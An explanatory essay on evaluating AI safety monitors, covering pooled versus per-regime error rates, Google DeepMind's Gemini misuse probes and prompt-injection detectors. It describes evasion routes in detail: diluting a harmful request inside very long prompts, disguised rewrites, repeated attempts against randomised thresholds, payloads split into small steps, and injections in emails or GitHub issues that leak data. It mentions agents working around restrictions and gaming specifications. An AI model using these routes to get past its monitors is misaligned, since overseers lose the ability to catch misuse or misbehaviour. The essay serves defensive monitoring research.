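# Evaluating AI safety monitors separately in routine use, under shift and under attack

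## Safety monitors, their error rates and what pooling does to them

A safety monitor scores the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system and flags those that look harmful. AI developers use monitors to catch misuse by people, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. They also use them to catch misbehaviour by AI systems, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) working around a restriction. Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Others are separate classifiers that read the text, or language models that review a whole transcript.

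Machine learning systems other than language models also use monitors. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, describe monitors for self-driving cars and drones. A component next to the perception model detects hazardous errors and raises an alert, and the rest of the vehicle changes course. Guerin and colleagues caution that a measured result holds for one monitored model in one range of operating conditions, and that similar performance is not guaranteed elsewhere.

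The information available to a monitor varies a good deal. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents processes the full conversation history, including the model's tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). In one case, an agent had split the construction of a payload into small steps, none of which looked obviously bad on its own. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, covers permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Flagging a problem does not prevent harm by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and intervention needs a person who can recognise the problem and has the power to act on it.

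### From scores to flags

Most monitors give each item a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) has language models score each action of a coding agent against 23 rules and flags the action when any score reaches 0.5. Lowering such a threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Some monitors instead give safer items higher scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm if the score drops below the threshold at any step, so a higher threshold means more alarms.

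A monitor that flags a conversation if any step trips the alarm has many chances to be wrong about a long conversation. If each harmless step had an independent 0.1% chance of tripping the alarm, a harmless conversation of 100 steps would trip it about 9.5% of the time. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step, per message or per session.

Evaluators have to choose the threshold using data they already have. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses a frozen threshold, one that an evaluator sets under one condition and applies unchanged under another. The threshold is the score that flags 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. Even on test data from the same benchmark, one of the paper's detectors flagged only 68% of hijacked sessions.

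### The rates and the regimes

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, so it depends on the traffic and not on the monitor.

Calculating any of these error rates requires the items' true labels, which a count of flags does not provide. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production guardrail for AI agents, says that the allow and block rates on its dashboards help engineers find cases to investigate, but that estimating error rates requires examples with known labels.

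A regime is a set of deployment conditions under which a monitor's error rates are roughly stable. The routine regime has ordinary traffic. The shifted regime has traffic unlike the data developers used to tune the monitor, and the attack regime has traffic that includes deliberate, repeated attempts at misuse. The transition window is the period after conditions change but before anyone retunes the monitor.

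Whether error rates cluster in this way has to be measured. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a fixed person detector on clean photographs and on photographs degraded in 17 ways, and measured its recall, false alarms and precision across thresholds. The results differed by an average of 0.009 between separate samples of the same condition and 0.13 between different conditions. The threshold that best balanced recall and precision was near 0.27 for clean images and near 0.05 for pixelated ones. Unrelated kinds of damage sometimes produced nearly the same errors, so two conditions with different names can belong to one regime.

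The proposal is for evaluators to report a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately for each regime, including the transition window, rather than only as rates pooled across all regimes. Readers can combine the separate rates to match whatever mix of traffic they expect, but they can't recover them from a pooled rate alone.

Monitors are hardest to evaluate in the transition window, the hours or days after a change. Few studies follow a monitor through this period, and Becker and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, compared test sets. One obstacle is that harmful items are rare. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a window of 5,000 items contains 0.5 harmful items on average, and if it contains none, the miss rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*,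 point out that the usual software conventions replace the undefined value with 0 or 1, which creates artificial steps in a monitoring dashboard.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Suppose that regime *r* contains $H_r$ harmful items, and that the monitor misses a share $m_r$ of them. It then misses $H_r m_r$ items in that regime. The pooled miss rate is all the misses divided by all the harmful items:

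$$m_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_r H_r m_r}{\sum_r H_r} = \sum_r w_r m_r, \qquad w_r = \frac{H_r}{\sum_s H_s}$$

The pooled miss rate is a weighted average of the miss rates in each regime, where each weight is the regime's share of the harmful items, not its share of traffic or time. A three-day attack can contain most of a year's harmful items and so dominate that year's average, but it will barely affect the average for a test set that includes few items from it. The pooled false-alarm rate and pooled precision are also weighted averages, with weights equal to each regime's share of the harmless items and of the flagged items, respectively.

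Pooled results depend heavily on the weights given to routine and transitional items, as an invented example shows. Monitor A catches 95% of harmful items in routine use and 40% in transition, while Monitor B catches 90% and 70%. With 900 routine and 100 transitional harmful items, A catches 855 + 40 = 895 of the 1,000 and B catches 810 + 70 = 880.

| Transitional share of harmful items | Pooled recall, A | Pooled recall, B |
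|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 14.3% (one seventh) | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 70.0% |

Let *w* be the share of transitional items. A scores 5 points higher than B on routine items and 30 points lower on transitional ones, so their pooled scores are equal when 5(1 − *w*) = 30*w*, which gives *w* = 1/7. Above that share, B ranks higher, even though neither monitor has changed. A developer who bought A because of the 89.5% figure would have a monitor that misses 60 of every 100 harmful items during a transition, while B misses 30.

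The pooled figure is a fair way to compare monitors if the test set matches future traffic and a miss does equal harm in every regime. Under those conditions, A is the better choice because it misses 105 items and B misses 120. Prati and de Faria accept pooling when errors are equally serious in every class, but warn that high accuracy on the majority can hide a drop on a minority. Developers rarely know the mix of harmful items in advance, and an attacker who finds the weak regime will change the mix on purpose. Giving every regime equal weight does not remove this difficulty, because equal weights are also a choice.

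Pooling has the same effect in real test sets. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. The defence had a pooled recall of 94.77% and a pooled false-alarm rate of 11.70%. Recall was 86.20% on the original malicious records, 97.01% on transformed records and 99.88% on synthetic ones. The false-alarm rate was 19.90% on original benign records and 3.21% on benign records placed inside added wrapper text. The pooled rate of 11.70% describes neither benign group, and it would have been lower if the corpus had contained more wrapped records. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, which are the closest in the corpus to independently collected material, recall was 85.84% and the false-alarm rate was 21.13%. These comparisons are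 between parts of one corpus and do not measure change over time.

### Precision moves when the monitor does not

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. Write π for the base rate, *t* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Out of all items, a share π*t* is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is harmless and flagged, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

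A monitor's precision depends on how common harmful items are, even when its threshold and error rates stay the same. For example, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% might check 10,000 items. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it raises on average 0.9 correct flags and 10 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. If one in 100 is harmful, it raises on average 90 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so its precision is about 90%.

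Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how precision changes with the base rate, using data where they could check every answer. They ran one detector of market-moving announcements over futures prices on three sets of dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, every candidate date was real and none of the detections was false. On first Fridays, 82% of the candidates were real and 9.0% of detections were false. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, about a tenth of the candidates were real and 81.7% of detections were false. Pooling the three sets gives a false share of 59.0%, which doesn't match the rate on any of them. Using the average precision on the first two sets to predict precision on the third would have given 95.5%, but the actual figure was 18.3%. The formula gives 17.7% when it uses the third set's own base rate and recall.

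Evaluations of AI monitors tend to use test sets in which harm is common. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and none varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session had an 87.9% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. But with its threshold fixed and 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

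Stating the base rate next to each precision figure helps, provided the base rate is plausible. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for foreseeing unethical actions before a model carries them out, reports precision at a base rate of 8% and counts a monitor as informative if it has a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that just met both thresholds would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. On traffic with one harmful item in 10,000, fewer than three in every thousand of its flags would be correct. Computer security teams see similarly low rates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were traced to real attacks.

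The base rate is also hard to estimate, because counting a monitor's flags can greatly overstate it. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10.9 items, overstating the base rate elevenfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives that, when violations are rare, this error depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and hardly at all on recall. The remedy is to estimate the false-alarm rate on a fresh labelled sample and correct for it.

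### Why the numbers change between regimes

A monitor's reported numbers can change from one regime to the next for four reasons, only some of which make detection worse. Three are changes in the data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls them label shift (the proportions of the classes change), covariate shift (the inputs change) and concept shift (the relation between inputs and labels changes). The fourth is an overloaded or failing monitoring system, which can lose harmful items even when the data stay the same.

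The mildest kind of shift is a change in the mix of harmful and harmless items. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different rates of a disease whose symptoms look the same in both. Precision differs between the hospitals, but the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same. A monitor's precision can likewise fall in a week with few harmful items even though it detects them as well as before, and retuning it would then be unnecessary. Prati and de Faria therefore look for real degradation in recall and the false-alarm rate rather than in precision and overall accuracy, which change with the base rate.

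Detection can actually get worse when items look different. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm place a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model judged from an image whether it had succeeded. One common failure was a hover, with the cube still in the gripper above the tray floor. Training used only the simulator's own record of success and raised the success rate from 66.8% in untrained runs to 97.0%, but the judge's miss rate on hovers rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

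The miss rate rose after training mainly because a larger share of hovers, 52% rather than 31%, happened below the tray's rim, where the rim can hide the gap beneath the cube. Below the rim, the judge missed 431 of 499 hovers in untrained runs and 82 of 91 in trained ones. At or above it, the judge missed 66 of 1,093 and 4 of 84. Within each group, the miss rate changed by only a few points. The size of the overall rise is uncertain because only 175 hovers remained after training (the 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 28.1 points), and part of the rise came from the way the researchers refitted the robot's controller. Misses per attempt, the better measure of whether the system is safer, fell from 5.0% to 0.9% because failures of any sort had become rare. The miss rate is the better measure of whether the monitor can still do its job.

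A change in the harmless items can also raise the false-alarm rate, which lowers precision even if the base rate stays the same. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with 7.6% precision flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark includes as difficult cases. With the attack rate held at 2%, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

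Changing the definition of harm changes a monitor's measured error rates, even if its flags stay the same. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful items, and the developer then widens its policy to cover 50 more items, of which the monitor already flags 10. The miss rate rises from 10% to 33%. The false-alarm rate falls, because ten flags that counted as false alarms now count as correct. The extra misses are real under the new policy. A narrower policy could just as easily make an unchanged monitor look better.

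How many harmful items are caught also depends on how many flags people can review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items needing review, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose the earlier monitor, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, watches ten million items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It raises about 10,900 flags, which take about 908 hours to review at five minutes each. If the reviewers have 500 hours, they can open 55% of the flags, and with no way to tell which ones matter, they will see about 495 of the 1,000 harmful items. The system as a whole therefore misses about half of the harmful items, although the monitor misses only 10%. Reviewing faster doesn't solve the problem. The same paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less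 and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

Monitoring software also fails under load. On a single accelerator chip, the slowest 1% of *Persona Guardrail*'s checks overran their 100-millisecond target once traffic reached 30 requests per second. A late check becomes a miss if the system lets the item through unchecked, or an interruption if the system holds the item for approval. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts a hazardous action as missed when the model provider returns an error, even though such errors also trigger a request for human approval.

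A monitor has zero recall on traffic it doesn't run on, whatever it would score on a test set. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

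These causes can also trigger one another. If the harmless traffic in the ten-million-item example doubles and the number of harmful items stays at 1,000, the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, because only the mix has changed. But the flags rise to about 20,900, the reviewers can still open only 6,000, and the share of harmful items that nobody looks at rises from about half to about three quarters.

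## Google's probes for misuse of Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which reports nine separate error rates for each of sixteen monitors, along with a weighted average of the nine. The monitors are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Such requests are hard to pick out because questions about attacking a system resemble questions about defending one, and both resemble everyday programming. The monitors read only the user's input, not the model's answer.

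Using a second language model to review every prompt might double the cost of the service if the reviewer were as capable as the model it monitored. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model reviewer.

### From a score per token to a score per prompt

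A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. The Gemini probes use the lists from the layer halfway through the model. In most designs, a small neural network condenses each list and the probe gives the token a score. A prompt can contain up to a million tokens, so the probe has to combine as many scores into one before comparing it with a threshold.

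The simplest method is to take the mean. If $x_j$ is the list of numbers for token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens and *w* is a set of learned weights, the prompt's score is

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score +10, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens next to 100 harmless tokens gives a mean of 4.5, so the probe flags it. The same request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives a mean of about −0.999, so the probe misses it, because the score is almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

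An attention probe uses a weighted mean. It learns two numbers for each token, a value $v_j$ and a relevance $s_j$, and computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probe computes several such averages, called heads, and adds them up. Relevance weights help, but longer prompts still dilute the harmful tokens. For 100 harmful tokens to carry half the total weight, each must weigh nine times as much as a harmless token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about 9,000 times as much in a prompt of 900,000. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large difference in weight.

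The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax avoids dilution by adding the highest token value from each head. Extra harmless text can't lower the score, but it can raise it, because each token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flag, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would be flagged about 59% of the time. Real token scores are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but the risk still grows with length.

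The researchers eventually chose a compromise that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a relevance-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as the score. The tokens around a stray high-scoring token usually lower its window's average, whereas a harmful request tends to be longer than ten tokens and can fill whole windows.

### Nine error rates and one test error

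Four of the nine rates are false-alarm rates, measured on short everyday prompts, short harmless questions about security, harmless multi-turn conversations about security, and harmless long prompts. The other five are miss rates, measured on short attacks, attacks that emerge over several turns, attacks inside long prompts, known jailbreaks (rewordings meant to get past a model's safeguards), and a red-team set of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of code, and the researchers built the long attacks in a similar way.

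The researchers trained most of the probes only on the short and multi-turn data, leaving out the long prompts, the jailbreaks and the red-team set. They set the thresholds on a narrower range of data, which contained only short everyday prompts and short attacks. Tests on any other kind of input therefore applied a fixed threshold to conditions absent from that data. Even the everyday prompts differed, because the researchers set thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested on coding prompts. Every test set differs from the training and tuning data in some way, so the study has no strictly routine regime, though short everyday prompts come closest to one.

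Several of the test sets are small. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 231 long attacks, 431 red-team prompts and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. A single conversation changes the rate for the harmless set by 1.6 points. A miss rate near 88% on 231 attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 92%.

The researchers combined the rates into a single weighted error to set thresholds and rank the designs. They gave false alarms on short or long everyday prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger a flag, but an occasional flag on a security question is acceptable. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, kept the run with the lowest error on the threshold-setting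 data, and reported its weighted error on the test sets as the "test error".

### What happened on long prompts

The table gives four figures for eight of the sixteen monitors.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Red-team set missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
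| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.52% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

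The plain attention probe has a test error of 3.53%, less than a percentage point above the selected probe's 2.64%. At the same threshold, it missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones, so an attacker could usually evade it by adding text. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts and few of the harmful ones, although Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long prompts as flagging too much.

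Two pairs of rows nearly isolate the effect of how a probe combines its token scores. The researchers trained the moving-average probe, a design from Anthropic, as an ordinary mean probe and changed only the combining step afterwards. With that change, misses on long attacks fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, but false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.55% on harmless long prompts and from 8.20% to 75.41% on harmless security conversations. When the researchers switched the attention probe from a weighted mean to a maximum, its misses on long attacks fell from 87.88% to zero, while its false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from zero to 43.97%. These pairs aren't perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose a threshold and a training run separately for each row.

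The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless to anyone who works with large codebases. This would have been hard to predict from short everyday prompts, of which it flagged 1.12%, compared with 0.3% for a MultiMax probe with fewer heads. The probe with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of harmless long prompts.

### What the average rewards

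The published equation does not fully explain how nine rates become one test error. Applying a weight to each rate separately gives about 7.3% for the attention probe, about twice the published 3.53%. All sixteen published figures do come out, to within rounding, if each weight multiplies the plain average of its group:

$$E = \frac{50\,\bar{F}_{\text{everyday}} + 5\,\bar{M} + 2\,\bar{F}_{\text{security}}}{57}$$

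Here $\bar{F}_{\text{everyday}}$ is the mean of the false-alarm rates on short and long everyday prompts, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of the five miss rates, and $\bar{F}_{\text{security}}$ is the mean of the false-alarm rates on harmless security questions and conversations. This formula is an inference from the numbers, and the paper's appendices do not confirm it.

If it is right, the miss rate on long attacks has a weight of 1/57, and the false-alarm rate on harmless long prompts has a weight of 25/57. The attention probe's 87.88% miss rate therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to its test error, while the MultiMax probe's 82.14% false-alarm rate adds about 36. These weights reflect a judgement about which errors matter most, whereas the weights in a pooled miss rate come from the mix of harmful items.

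Probes with similar test errors can fail on different attacks. A 20-head version of the selected design has a test error of 2.74%, and an early design from an automated search has 2.87%. The 20-head probe missed 3.62% of known jailbreaks and 50.58% of the red-team set, while the design from the search missed 42.28% and 28.07%. A developer who chose between them on the 0.13-point gap in test error would also be choosing which kind of attack to miss more often, probably without realising it.

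The ranking also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the study, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the resulting miss rates were extremely high, and they published both sets of results. Gemini 2.5 Flash makes a yes-or-no judgement with no threshold to adjust, so its nine error rates are the same under either weighting. But it has the lowest test error of sixteen monitors with the later weights and the eighth lowest of fifteen with the earlier ones. The attention probe, retuned to the earlier weights, ranked ahead of Flash even though it missed 92.21% of long attacks.

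Developers do need a single figure for some purposes. They have to weigh misses against false alarms to choose a threshold, rank training runs to pick one out of 100, and give an automated search over thousands of designs a score to improve. The weighted error served all three purposes here, and reporting the nine rates beside it limits how much it can mislead readers.

A single figure can also be based on the worst result instead of an average. In an automated search early in the project, the researchers scored each design by its largest weighted error. False alarms had a weight of 200 on short everyday prompts and 40 on long ones, and missed attacks had a weight of 4, whether short or long. A probe that misses 87.88% of long attacks therefore has a score of at least 3.5, however well it does elsewhere. But improvements in any condition except the worst leave the score unchanged, and this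 version did not include jailbreaks.

### Two ways to repair the failure

The direct fix is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts. Its test error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe in the study, so the architecture can evidently handle long prompts when trained on them. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerator chips' memory and the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out.

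The comparison with the other probes may not be exact, because the researchers may have tested this probe on a different sample. The rates in the other rows fit a sample of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts, but neither of this probe's two long-prompt rates gives a whole number of prompts at those sizes. The repair was also specific to length, and the retrained probe still missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of the red-team set.

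Better probe architectures achieved much of the same gain without training on long prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Another strong design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. This design, found after about 2,500 were tried, uses both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts, with a test error of 2.53%.

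The AlphaEvolve result is a weaker test of generalisation. AlphaEvolve trained its candidate probes on short prompts but scored them using some long ones, so long prompts influenced which architecture it chose. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this distorted the result much, since the same architecture also did well with a different model and different data.

The evidence that the new architectures beat the old ones is fairly strong. The researchers resampled their training runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole selection. The selected probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. These figures account for random variation between training runs but not for the uncertainty from small test sets.

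The team also tested its architectures on public classification tasks, using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The training and test data came from the same source, so the test involved no shift. The attention probe performed as well as the best of the others, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. A developer who ran only this kind of test would have had good reason to deploy the attention probe, and would not have known that it would miss seven out of eight attacks in very long prompts.

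Length also affected the language models used as reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.42%, and the smaller Flash-Lite 55.41%. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. But in their main results, that probe has a higher test error (2.50%) than Flash (2.04%) or Pro (2.21%), though the probes are clearly cheaper to run.

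### Deliberate evasion

Neither repair helped much with disguised requests. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 42.46% of the red-team set, which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced by rewriting those attacks. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, and the probe would then be right to let it through. To guard against this, the researchers had a model check that the answer to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as an unprotected model's answer to the original.

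The selected probe missed only 2.41% of known jailbreaks, a lower rate than for undisguised attacks. Its miss rate on freshly written disguises was nearly 18 times as high. An evaluation that used only public jailbreaks would make disguised attacks look easier to catch than undisguised ones. At least for this probe, attacks are too varied to treat as a single regime.

A miss rate per prompt also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The researchers gave an attacking model up to ten turns on each of 100 harmful requests and told it after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. The feedback did not help, because ten separate first attempts succeeded more often than ten attempts that built on one another. About 20% of single attempts succeeded, and 26% did after the researchers optimised the attacking model's instructions. If every request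 had a 26% chance on each independent attempt, 95% would succeed within ten attempts. The real share would be lower, because some requests succeed almost every time and others almost never.

Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker, because a developer who tracks flags by account may see several failures before a success and could suspend the account. Kramár and colleagues regard user-level measures as a complement to probes, and acknowledge that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

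### Adding a larger model

The selected probe would raise too many false alarms to be used alone, even on short everyday prompts. It flagged 0.7% of these prompts and caught 91.42% of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 77 false flags for every correct one. A cascade reduces this problem by sending uncertain cases to a language model. The probe clears any prompt that scores at or below a threshold $\tau_1$ and flags any at or above a higher threshold $\tau_2$, and the language model decides the rest.

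A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. It can do better than either part alone because it sends Flash the prompts that the probe is most likely to get wrong. The paper puts the share of prompts sent to Flash at 8% in one place and about 3% in another, for the same setting. The gain is uncertain because the researchers used the test data to find the best pairs of thresholds, and they warn that most of the error bars overlap.

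The cascade inherits the probe's confident mistakes. Let *s* be the probe's score for a harmful prompt in regime *r*, and let $\ell_r$ be the language model's miss rate on the harmful prompts that reach it. The cascade's miss rate is

$$m_r = P_r(s \le \tau_1) + P_r(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2)\,\ell_r$$

The language model cannot affect the first term. If a probe averages a harmful request into a million harmless tokens, the score can fall well below $\tau_1$, and the prompt never reaches the language model, which might have caught it. A shift can also push many more harmless prompts into the middle band, which would raise costs and slow reviews. A cascade's performance therefore has to be measured separately on long prompts and on disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues gave nine separate rates for single monitors, but for cascades they plotted only overall test error against cost.

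They also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can allow finer control over the trade-off between cost and error. In a misuse monitor, however, an attacker could exploit this by resending the same prompt until the random choice let it through. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, so a developer who wants the fewest errors can avoid the problem.

### The probes in use

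By January 2026 Google had put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They do not give error rates for live traffic. All their comparisons are between fixed test sets, which cannot show how error rates changed in the days after Google switched the probes on, or how quickly detection would fall if users began sending longer prompts.

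Google's later statements describe its safeguards more broadly. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Tulsee Doshi, a senior director of product management at Google, said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) that these safeguards make Gemini 3.6 Flash "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks" and that training had minimised refusals of beneficial requests. These claims correspond to fewer misses under attack and fewer refusals in ordinary use, but the statement gives no figures for either and doesn't mention probes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) evaluates the coverage of misuse safeguards separately from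 their robustness to adversarial attack, and within each it separates cybersecurity from chemical and biological harm.

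## Prompt-injection detectors moved to new attack sources

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will read. It works because the model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. The attacker doesn't have to use the system directly. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, list three cases from real products. A single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories. A message in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI leak content from private channels.

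A prompt-injection detector is a monitor that scores incoming text before the model acts on it. Attackers can reword their instructions, or move them from chat prompts into emails and tables, and the developer will have no examples of these new attacks. Testing the detector on more text from its training sources doesn't measure how well it detects them.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the usual test overstates a detector's performance. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails and tool results. The detectors were linear probes on a language model's activations.

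Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the items, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every test item therefore has very similar items in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one. Fomin merged two password datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17, so each round trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the other.

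The difference matters because a probe can score well by recognising where a text came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless items. A probe that learned to spot the formatting of the Enron corpus, a collection of office emails, could label all of those emails harmless without having learned anything about attacks. By the published counts, a classifier that always recognised the dataset and guessed its more common label would be right on about 90% of the items. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a classifier given the same activations identified the right one 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

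Fomin compared the two tests by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless item.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. For Llama, the probe misordered 0.4% of attack-and-harmless pairs under cross-validation and 8.8%, or 22 times as many, when the dataset was left out of training.

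Part of this fall may come from how the AUROC is computed. The left-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Accuracy on a single dataset, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, avoids this problem. Six of the datasets had an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on the same source with and without that source in training.

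| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

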